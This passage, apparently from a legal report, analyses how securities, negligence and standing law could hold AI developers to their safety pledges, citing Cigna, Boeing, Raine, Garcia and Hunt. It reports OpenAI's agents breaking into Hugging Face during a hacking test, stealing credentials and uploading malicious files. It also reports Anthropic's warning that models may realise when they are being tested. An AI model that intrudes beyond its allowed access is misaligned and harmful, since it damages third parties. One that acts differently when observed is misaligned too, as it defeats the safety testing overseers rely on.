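The health insurer Cigna told shareholders that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Its code of ethics stressed the importance of doing things the right way. In January 2016 the government barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious and widespread violations, and the share price fell. Shareholders sued, but in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld the dismissal of their case. The judges considered the statements too generic for an investor to rely on. They also thought Cigna's description of the rules as complicated and changing suggested caution rather than confidence about its compliance.

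Investors in the Brazilian mining company Vale did better. In January 2019 a Vale dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Vale had told investors that outside auditors had certified its dams as stable. The investors alleged that Vale knew the dam was unsafe and that the auditors were not truly independent. In May 2020 a federal judge in Brooklyn let their claims against the company go forward. In 2022 a federal judge in Chicago let Boeing's shareholders sue over some of the assurances the company gave after the first of two 737 MAX crashes. Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, so neither decided whether the company had committed fraud.

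The statement "We follow our safety framework" falls between the statements in the Cigna and Vale cases. On its own it sounds like Cigna's assurance, but it refers to a document that may contain specific duties. If the framework required a named test and the developer didn't run it, an investor has a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. If she complains only that the safeguards were not "adequate", she will probably lose. Numerical statements are the easiest to challenge. For example, Wang and Soni report Anthropic's statement that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic's own records would show whether that figure is correct.

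### Stricter liability for a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must file with the SEC a registration statement, which includes the prospectus it gives investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, someone who buys those shares can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to make it accurate. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, or usually that she relied on the registration statement. The company can reduce what it owes by showing that something else caused her loss. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

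The best precedent for suing over a safety statement is *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014). JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, described in its prospectus the equipment it used to control pollution and the staff who monitored its waste around the clock. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing when they bought their shares. The Second Circuit revived the case because the description could have reassured investors about a problem JinkoSolar knew it had. An AI developer that describes its testing teams and release procedures in similar detail runs the same risk if it leaves out serious problems it knows about.

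Anthropic's prospectus contains far more warnings than assurances. The public filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In the draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, it added that models may realise when they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also warned investors about its central aim, writing "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

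According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic committed to keep testing models before release but did not guarantee that its safety measures would work. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access on its own initiative but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. A shareholder who read all this would have trouble claiming that Anthropic had promised a safe model or a pause.

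The warnings protect the company less if what they warn of has already happened. In a 2021 case about a security flaw at Google, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility when it has already occurred. So if Anthropic had released a model that its staff knew lacked adequate safeguards, a warning that this might happen would not protect it. This reasoning would not apply if the public already knew, as it did about the break-ins by Anthropic's AI agents that the company disclosed before the offering.

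Section 11 also limits who can recover and how much. The plaintiff must trace her shares to the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). An investor who received Anthropic shares at $83 in the offering can do this easily. Someone who bought on the Nasdaq may not be able to, because her shares might have come from an employee. According to The Tech Portal, employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

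An investor who sues over a falsehood in the prospectus can claim roughly the price she paid, or the offer price if that was lower, minus what the shares are worth when she sues. Suppose the falsehood comes to light and the shares fall to $73. An investor who paid the offer price of $83 can claim $10 a share. One who paid $111.50 on the first morning of trading can also claim only $10, and only if she can trace her shares to the offering. If every share in the base offering qualified, the total would be about $9.8 billion. An investor who still holds her shares can claim nothing if they are worth more than $83 when she sues.

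### Amodei's promise on listing day

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the firmest recent statement about safety on the day the company's shares started trading. He promised that Anthropic would not rush to train or release its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His statement goes further than the prospectus, as thezvi reads it.

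Suppose that Anthropic rushes out a model in 2027 and its shares fall after an accident. An investor would have to show that Amodei didn't mean the promise he made in November 2026, but his later conduct suggests he did. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay work on its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic’s CEO Just Warned AI Is Moving Too Fast Again* (2026). The promise also depends on Anthropic's own "confidence", which an outsider can hardly measure.

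A 1995 statute gives companies a further defence for statements about the future. Investors generally cannot sue over a forecast or plan if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic cannot use this defence for its prospectus. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers a message that the chief executive issued on listing day. Even without the statute, judges often reject claims over forecasts that came with specific warnings, which is one reason for the 93 pages of warnings.

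### When the share price does not fall

An investor who proves that a company lied about its safety tests still loses a Rule 10b-5 case if the lie did not affect the share price. This could happen if the company never gained anything from the statement, or if nobody sold their shares when the truth came out.

Goldman Sachs defeated a shareholder class action over statements such as "our clients' interests always come first". The shareholders had sued after the government publicly accused the bank of hiding conflicts of interest from clients and its share price fell. In 2021 the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the price. In 2023 the Second Circuit ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a class, because the bank's assurances were too general compared with the specific bad news. A developer accused of skipping one test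 would make the same argument about a general statement that it takes safety seriously.

Economists try to isolate the effect of a piece of news with an event study. In its simplest form, they calculate

abnormal return = r − β × m,

where r is the day's change in the company's share price, m is the change in the market and β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic's shares fell 6.6% while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4%, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026). If β is 1, the abnormal return is −5.2%. If β is 2, it is −3.8%. After four days of trading nobody could estimate β with any confidence. The drop also came during a sell-off across AI shares, so an economist would want to compare Anthropic with other AI companies.

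Six days later, when Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9%. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated news alert, linked the rise to a higher revenue estimate and to Anthropic's addition to a major share index, and it listed the delay as bad news, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors were rewarding caution. If investors do see safety work mainly as a cost, news that a developer had skipped some of it might even raise the share price.

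A serious accident would make the loss easier to prove. Vale's shares fell because a dam collapsed, and the investors could argue that Vale had hidden the risk of a collapse from them. An AI developer's shareholders may likewise have to wait for a disaster before they have a good case.

### Suing directors over failed oversight

Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. They must usually ask the board to sue first or show that asking would be futile. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can win if the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or if they had such a system and deliberately ignored its warnings, but not if the directors merely used bad judgment.

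Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors after the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety, and had no procedure for managers to bring safety problems to it. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, refused to dismiss the case. It settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, and the victims' families received none of it.

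AI developers seem to have learned from cases like this. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The signatories of the White House Accord agreed that a board committee would receive reports on their controls. A committee that meets and keeps minutes makes it very hard to prove that the directors had no system. But if managers warned the committee that a model had failed a test and the directors did nothing, those minutes would be the best evidence of it.

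A bigger obstacle is that Delaware judges mostly reserve liability of this kind for companies that broke the law. In 2022 one judge dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had exploited to reach its customers, partly because the shareholders had not tied the directors' failures to a violation of law. A developer that breaks only its own voluntary framework looks more like SolarWinds than like Boeing, which was subject to detailed aviation rules.

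### Enforcing a public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

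Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. A 2% stake was worth about $22 billion at the offer price. At $106.45 a share, the price MarketBeat reported on 30 November, 18,789 shares were enough to meet the $2 million threshold, and a wealthy donor or a few pension funds could easily hold that many. OpenAI's shareholders still need the full 2%.

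Bringing the suit is much easier than winning it. A board satisfies its duty if its decision was informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. Directors who read the test results, discussed them and released the model anyway would usually win. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Courts have issued very few rulings on the balancing duty, so it is unclear how a judge would treat a board that had never discussed a serious danger.

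OpenAI's charter is stricter on paper. CNA reports that on safety and security, it requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests. A shareholder who found board papers weighing a safety delay against lost revenue would have a simpler argument than one who had to challenge how the board balanced competing interests. It is unclear whether she would need to own 2% of the shares to sue, because section 367 sets that threshold for suits over the duty to balance, and this clause tells directors not to balance.

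### Whose losses count

Investors sue to recover their own losses, and their interests can conflict with public safety. If a developer hides a dangerous flaw and the news costs shareholders $5 billion, those who bought at the inflated price may have a claim under these laws, but people injured by the model do not. The company pays whatever part of a settlement its insurance doesn't cover, which partly shifts the cost to current shareholders, some of whom may be plaintiffs. Investors could also sue over a hidden precaution. If Anthropic had hidden its six-week delay and its shares had dropped when the news came out, investors could have brought a fraud claim, even though the delay probably made the public safer.

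Securities law also gives developers a reason to promise less. The easiest way to avoid these suits is to replace "outside experts test every model" with "we may not be able to test every model adequately". That tells investors how uncertain the company is, but it leaves the public with a weaker promise. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, however, told the Associated Press that listed companies will release much more information because investors keep asking for it and the companies want their trust. If he is right, investors' requests for information may help the public more than their lawsuits.

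## Does breaking its own safety policy make a developer negligent?

A developer is not negligent just because it broke its own safety policy. But someone the developer has injured can usually show the policy to a jury as evidence of carelessness, even if she never used the product, owned no shares and had not heard of the policy. Negligence requires an injury, so nobody can sue a developer for negligence if it skips a promised test and no one is injured as a result.

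### What an injured person must prove

A negligence plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, which is the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. She also has to prove that the developer breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that the breach caused her an injury the law compensates, such as bodily harm or property damage.

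Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to test whether each new model can write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developer releases a model without the test. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient who misses emergency treatment suffers brain damage. A judge would first decide whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that, by default, a company owes reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Courts are more hesitant to find a duty when a criminal directly caused the harm, and states differ. If the judge finds a duty, a jury normally decides the rest of the case.

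The framework helps the patient show that the misuse was foreseeable, a question that comes before whether skipping the test was careless. The developer included a ransomware test because it expected criminals to try this, so it can hardly claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies' public warnings.

### A policy as evidence of reasonable care

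Courts treat an industry's common practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a company can follow that practice and still be negligent. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when two of the barges sank in a gale. Radio bulletins had forecast the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and tug owners didn't generally supply them at the time. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

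If most frontier developers test for ransomware, a jury can infer that a developer that doesn't is careless. But a developer can be found negligent for not testing even if few others test. For example, if thieves stole a model from one of the eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights in Wang and colleagues' study, and used it to hurt someone, the company could not escape liability by showing that the other ten also scored zero.

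Courts treat a company's own rules in much the same way. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that jurors could consider a police department's safety rules for emergency driving when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. Jurors could still find that an officer had been careful enough despite breaking a rule, or careless despite following every rule. Most states take roughly this approach.

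New York law is less favorable to plaintiffs. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman sued after another patron, returning to his seat in the dark, fell on her. The opera house had a policy that ushers should escort latecomers, but no usher had escorted him. The state's highest court ruled against her, saying that when a company's rule requires more than reasonable care, breaking it is not evidence of negligence.

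A developer's lawyers will argue that a test it skipped went beyond reasonable care. A judge might well agree if no rival runs the test and the framework describes it as an experiment. The argument is weaker if the framework states that a model can't be safely released without the test, because the developer has then more or less said that reasonable care requires it.

Old versions of a policy also remain useful in a negligence case, though often not in a contract case. Someone injured in 2027 could still offer Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause as evidence of what the company once thought a careful developer should do. Anthropic would answer that it had learned more since then. But if a developer tightens its policy after an accident, the plaintiff generally can't use the change to prove negligence, because companies would otherwise be afraid to improve their policies.

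### Putting numbers on a skipped test

Hand returned to the question of care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. He suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. For a skipped safety test, the comparison is

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where B is the cost of the test, p₀ the probability of an accident without it, p₁ the probability with it, and L the loss if the accident happens. If B is smaller than the right-hand side, skipping the test was careless.

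Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ransomware test costs $2 million, including the cost of delaying the release. Without the test, there is a 0.1% chance of a serious attack that would cause $5 billion in losses. The test would reveal the danger in time in 60% of cases, so it lowers the chance of an attack to 0.04%. The expected saving is 0.06% of $5 billion, or $3 million. That is more than the test costs, so the developer breached its duty by skipping it.

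Modest changes to these estimates reverse the result. If the chance of an attack was only 1 in 5,000, the saving falls to $600,000 and skipping the test was reasonable. If the test catches 30% of the dangers instead of 60%, the saving is $1.5 million, which is also too little to justify the test. Each side would hire experts to argue about the estimates, and nobody has good data on how often an untested model causes a disaster.

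The developer's own documents may be the best evidence available for this calculation. If its framework describes ransomware attacks as a severe risk, it is harder for the developer to argue later that L, the size of the potential loss, was small. A $2 million budget for the test suggests that the developer thought the test was worth that much when it set the budget. The calculation is mainly an aid for judges and lawyers, though. Judges in California tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation.

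The 60% figure also matters when the patient has to prove causation, because she must show that her injury would probably not have happened if the developer had run the test. At 60% she might succeed, provided the developer would have acted on a bad result. At 30% she would probably lose, even if the possible losses were $50 billion and skipping a $2 million test was plainly careless. Negligence law is therefore weakest for tests that rarely catch anything but are worth running because the danger is so great, and many tests for catastrophic risks may be like this.

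### When a promise creates a duty

People generally don't have to protect strangers from a danger that someone else created, but a person who undertakes to protect others may have to do it carefully. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but that once ships relied on the light, the Coast Guard had to keep it working or warn them that it had failed.

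For private parties, courts usually start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Section 323 covers harm to the person the defendant undertook to protect, and section 324A covers harm to third parties. Under either section, the plaintiff must show, besides a broken undertaking, that the defendant's carelessness increased the risk or that she was harmed because someone relied on the undertaking. Under section 324A, she can instead show that the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed her.

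Whether breaking a promise increased the risk of harm depends on what the court compares that risk with. Suppose a developer announces that it will watch for users who are planning violence and alert the police, then quietly stops after three months. People are in more danger than if the developer had kept its promise, but in no more danger than if it had never made one. The third edition of the Restatement, like many courts, uses the second comparison, so a victim of one of those users could not show an increased risk. She would have to prove reliance instead, and a school district's decision to cancel its own monitoring service because of the announcement would be good evidence of that.

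A developer could also argue that a promise is not an undertaking until the developer takes some step towards performing it, a question that section 323 leaves open. Both sections also concern services that the defendant performs for someone else, and a developer that tests its own model is arguably working for itself. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the toxicity of silicone for an affiliate that made the implants. The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because the company had no reason at the time to see that research as necessary for the women's protection.

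A plaintiff often won't need the undertaking rule, because a developer that trains and releases a dangerous model has created the danger, and the ordinary duty of care applies. The rule matters more when a developer promises to do something it otherwise had no duty to do, such as acting on a report of abuse.

The facts alleged in an April 2026 suit are close to this. The anonymous plaintiff, Jane Doe, says that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces the complaint. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system had closed his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and an employee reopened it the next day. Doe reported him in November 2025. She alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised "appropriate action"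 and then did nothing.

A promise to one named person who has asked for help looks much more like an undertaking than a policy on a website does. Doe would still have to show that she relied on it, for example by putting off a request for a restraining order. OpenAI disputes at least part of what she alleges. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports OpenAI's statement that it had suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered the account to stay locked until a hearing in May, but that temporary order didn't decide whether OpenAI owed Doe a duty. A Yahoo executive had also promised to help Cecilia Barnes. She lost her claim under section 323 because of Section 230, but her claim on the promise itself survived.

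Outside evaluators may be more exposed to liability under the undertaking rule than developers are, because they clearly perform a service for someone else. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that had the magazine's seal of approval. She said she had bought them because of the seal. An auditor who carelessly certifies a model under the White House Accord could face a similar claim from a customer who relied on the certificate.

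### What the chatbot-death suits have decided

Most negligence suits against chatbot developers are about deaths, and no court appears to have decided after a trial whether a developer was negligent. The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida.

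In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. One of Garcia's allegations was that the app did not confirm users' ages. On negligence, Conway accepted that a company that releases such an app to the public may owe users a duty because it has created a foreseeable risk. She also let Garcia's product-liability claims over defective design and missing warnings continue. In some states, a plaintiff can win such claims without proving carelessness.

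Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about features such as the missing age check, but not where she complained about the ideas the characters expressed. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* notes that this followed a similar distinction in suits over social media. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still open after the ruling whether a chatbot is a product, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Conway found it was one. Both descriptions are partly right. Conway was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, and the case settled in early 2026, so no jury heard Garcia's allegations.

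*Raine v. OpenAI* is more directly about safety policies. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week to launch the model a day before a Google event. In October they added an allegation that OpenAI had loosened its written rules for how its models handle self-harm. They say the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss the subject. They allege that OpenAI then instructed it not to end such conversations in May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o launched, and removed suicide from the list of topics the model had to refuse in February 2025.

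The parents can use the planned schedule to show what OpenAI considered adequate before it had a reason to hurry, and the old rules to show that it knew of a safer way to respond. OpenAI could answer that a suicidal teenager may be worse off if the model abruptly refuses to talk to him. That is a reasonable position, and a jury would need evidence from psychiatrists to assess it.

In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI blames Adam's death on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The weakest part of this defence is the claim that his use was unforeseeable, because a company that writes rules for conversations about suicide clearly expects them. OpenAI's claim that it did not cause his death is more serious. His parents must show that longer testing would probably have exposed the problem,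 that OpenAI would have fixed it, and that Adam would then have lived. In early 2026, Mondaq reported that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

Raine is one of the suits against OpenAI that a San Francisco judge has coordinated. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an advocacy organisation filed four more on 14 October and expects them to join the coordinated cases. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings in those cases, according to National Law Review. If a judge agrees that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, the plaintiffs would lose their product-liability claims, and their negligence claims would matter more.

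The closest verdict comes from a social media case. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded her millions of dollars. In June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta said it expected an appeal court to reverse that ruling. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge relied on evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her, regardless of the content she saw. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot, because its developer designs the system that writes the content.

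### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a case in which a model being tested writes a computer worm, which escapes and damages other people's machines. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. The real incident was smaller, but it avoids several of the difficulties in the chatbot cases. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, the agents left records, and no user or criminal came between the developer and the harm.

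OpenAI would also have trouble blaming its agents, because a California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable precautions and that nobody could have predicted the attack. Whether that defense succeeded would depend heavily on what its staff had seen in earlier tests. A nonprofit that has sued over the incident alleges that OpenAI already knew its agents were misbehaving without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

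Hugging Face wouldn't need a safety pledge to establish that OpenAI owed it a duty, because OpenAI created the danger by running the test. A pledge would help it prove that OpenAI breached that duty. If OpenAI's framework called for a particular kind of isolation during such tests and OpenAI left it out, Hugging Face's lawyers would show the jury that requirement. OpenAI might reply that Hugging Face should have secured its own systems better. In California, any fault on Hugging Face's part would reduce its damages proportionately but would not defeat the claim.

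The hardest question is what Hugging Face lost. Courts generally don't allow negligence claims for pure economic loss, financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the plaintiff's body or property. After a 2015 gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that those businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence because the leak had not damaged their property. The court worried that allowing such claims would leave no sensible way to limit liability.

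Hugging Face has a stronger claim than the shops near Aliso Canyon because the agents entered its own systems. In its complaint, the nonprofit states that the agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Hugging Face could argue that the malicious files damaged its servers as a vandal damages a building, and that the cost of investigators and repairs resulted from that damage. Courts have disagreed about whether altered data counts as damaged property. If a company's own systems were untouched and it was unable to work just because Hugging Face was offline, it would very likely recover nothing.

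Hugging Face might do better with a claim under California's computer-access statute, which lets the owner of a computer system recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered it. Pure economic loss is therefore less of an obstacle. But the statute covers only those who "knowingly" access a system, and it is debatable whether a company that merely failed to watch its agents knows what they are doing. Hugging Face could also argue that testing autonomous hacking agents is an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a city, for which a company is liable even if it was careful. But courts rarely recognize new activities of this kind.

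Hugging Face, the best-placed negligence plaintiff so far, has not tested any of these arguments in court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Negotiating is a sensible choice for a company that has to work with OpenAI, but it leaves other victims without a precedent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology did sue, on 29 September 2026. The group accepts that it was not the victim of the attack, and it relies on the UCL and the computer-access statute rather than negligence. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit was "completely without merit".

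### How much force does this give a voluntary standard?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) relies on the tugboat case to argue that "voluntary AI standards already carry legal force" through the law of negligence. These standards include the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The paper is right that a jury may hold a company to a standard that no statute imposes. But the tugboat owners lost even though they had followed the normal practice of their trade, so the case better supports ignoring a weak industry standard than enforcing a strong one. A jury can also decide that a company was careful enough even though it ignored the NIST framework.

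Misuse by third parties is another obstacle. Relatives of people killed or hurt in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI because the accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three such suits, arguing that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Courts now tend to let a case continue if the misuse was foreseeable, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over misuse the manufacturers could foresee. States could split over AI in the same way. A pledge to guard against a particular kind of misuse would help a plaintiff show that the misuse was foreseeable, but it wouldn't help with a judge who thinks such suits are bad policy.

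Many victims will also be unable to prove causation. Someone who loses her savings to a thief may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. If she does find out, the developer can blame the company that modified the model, or the bank. Hugging Face's position is unusual because investigators could trace the attack to one developer within days.

The damage may also be more than a developer can pay. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that would cost ten times its value than one that would cost exactly its value. This objection has become somewhat weaker since van der Merwe and colleagues raised it in 2024. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the price of its November 2026 share offering, which would cover almost any industrial accident in history. But much of that value depends on investors'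 confidence in the company's future, and would disappear in the week after a catastrophe, when victims needed compensation. The United States deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance and capping their liability.

The most worrying objection for supporters of safety pledges is that negligence law may punish the companies that write strict ones. If a developer promises twelve tests and runs eleven, a plaintiff can use the broken promise as evidence, which wouldn't exist if the developer had promised nothing. The Indiana Supreme Court took this concern seriously in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). A customer had slipped on a wet floor, and the trial judge told the jurors that the store's safety manual tended to show what the company regarded as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may choose to be more careful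 than the law requires and shouldn't be penalized for trying.

The worry is real but easy to exaggerate. The Indiana court rejected the jury instruction but did not object to the jury seeing the manual. A company without a policy still owes the ordinary duty of care, and the plaintiff can show the jury what its rivals do. If five developers run a ransomware test before every release, the plaintiff can use their frameworks as evidence against a sixth that has none. The sixth would have to explain why it skipped a test that its competitors could all afford. Its conduct would be harder to defend than that of the company that ran eleven tests out of twelve, unless the missing test was the one that would have prevented the injury.

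## Can anyone sue before a disaster happens?

Most plaintiffs so far sued after a loss, such as losing money or the death of a child. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI would rather sue before anyone is hurt. In federal court they will almost always fail, because plaintiffs there must have suffered an injury or be about to suffer one. Some state courts are more open to such suits, and in November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a California court to freeze the development of more capable AI. No American court appears to have ordered a developer to stop work because of a possible future catastrophe.

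### Standing in federal court

The US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court interprets these words to require that every plaintiff have standing, which means a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. An injury that has not happened yet must be imminent.

Suppose a woman in Seattle believes that a developer's next model will help terrorists make a pathogen. She has not been harmed yet. Any attack would be the terrorists' own choice, and they might use another company's model. A court order against one developer might not make her any safer.

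The Supreme Court considered how likely a future injury must be in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers and human rights groups had challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls with people abroad. The court ruled five to four that they lacked standing to sue because the injury was not "certainly impending". Some of them had already spent money on travelling to meet their contacts in person, but the majority held that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a hypothetical danger. In a footnote, the majority accepted that a "substantial risk" of injury had sometimes been enough.

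Some judges have accepted a statistical risk of harm as an injury. In 2006 an environmental group with nearly 500,000 members challenged a federal rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimated that each person had about a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting skin cancer in their lifetime because of the rule. At that rate, two or three of the group's members would be expected to get skin cancer, and a federal appeals court in Washington held that the group had standing to sue.

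An AI catastrophe is harder to treat this way. Scientists could estimate the cancer risk from what they knew about sunlight and skin, but nobody has comparable data on AI disasters. The harm might also come all at once. If a disaster that would kill all 500,000 members has a 1% chance of happening, the expected number of deaths is 5,000, yet there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. A judge could not infer, as the judges in the ozone case did, that some members will be hurt.

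### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, sued OpenAI in federal court there in May 2025, representing himself. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he borrowed the word "insane" to describe how fast OpenAI was developing and releasing models. He asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. He also alleged that OpenAI had removed guardrails against misinformation in April 2025 despite its public commitments to safety.

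Hunt brought claims for public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design, and a fifth under the public trust doctrine, which requires Hawaii's government to conserve natural resources for the public. Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed all five that September. *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) discusses standing to sue over AI risk in unusual detail.

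Otake italicised the verbs in Hunt's complaint, which said, for example, that professional jobs "could face" disruption and that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian cultural knowledge. She considered these harms too speculative to be "certainly impending" and too general to be concrete. She didn't discuss whether a "substantial risk" of harm would have been enough, but Hunt would probably have failed anyway, because he had not explained how any of these harms would hurt him more than his neighbours.

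Hunt replied that his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy gave him a personal stake, and he cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that had accepted similar arguments. Otake answered that federal courts apply their own, stricter test. She cited a 1988 ruling against a computer expert who had challenged a policy of launching nuclear missiles in response to a computerised warning. The judges thought his professional insight was irrelevant. Standing depends on who will be hurt, and an expert who recognises a danger is no more likely than anyone else to be hurt by it.

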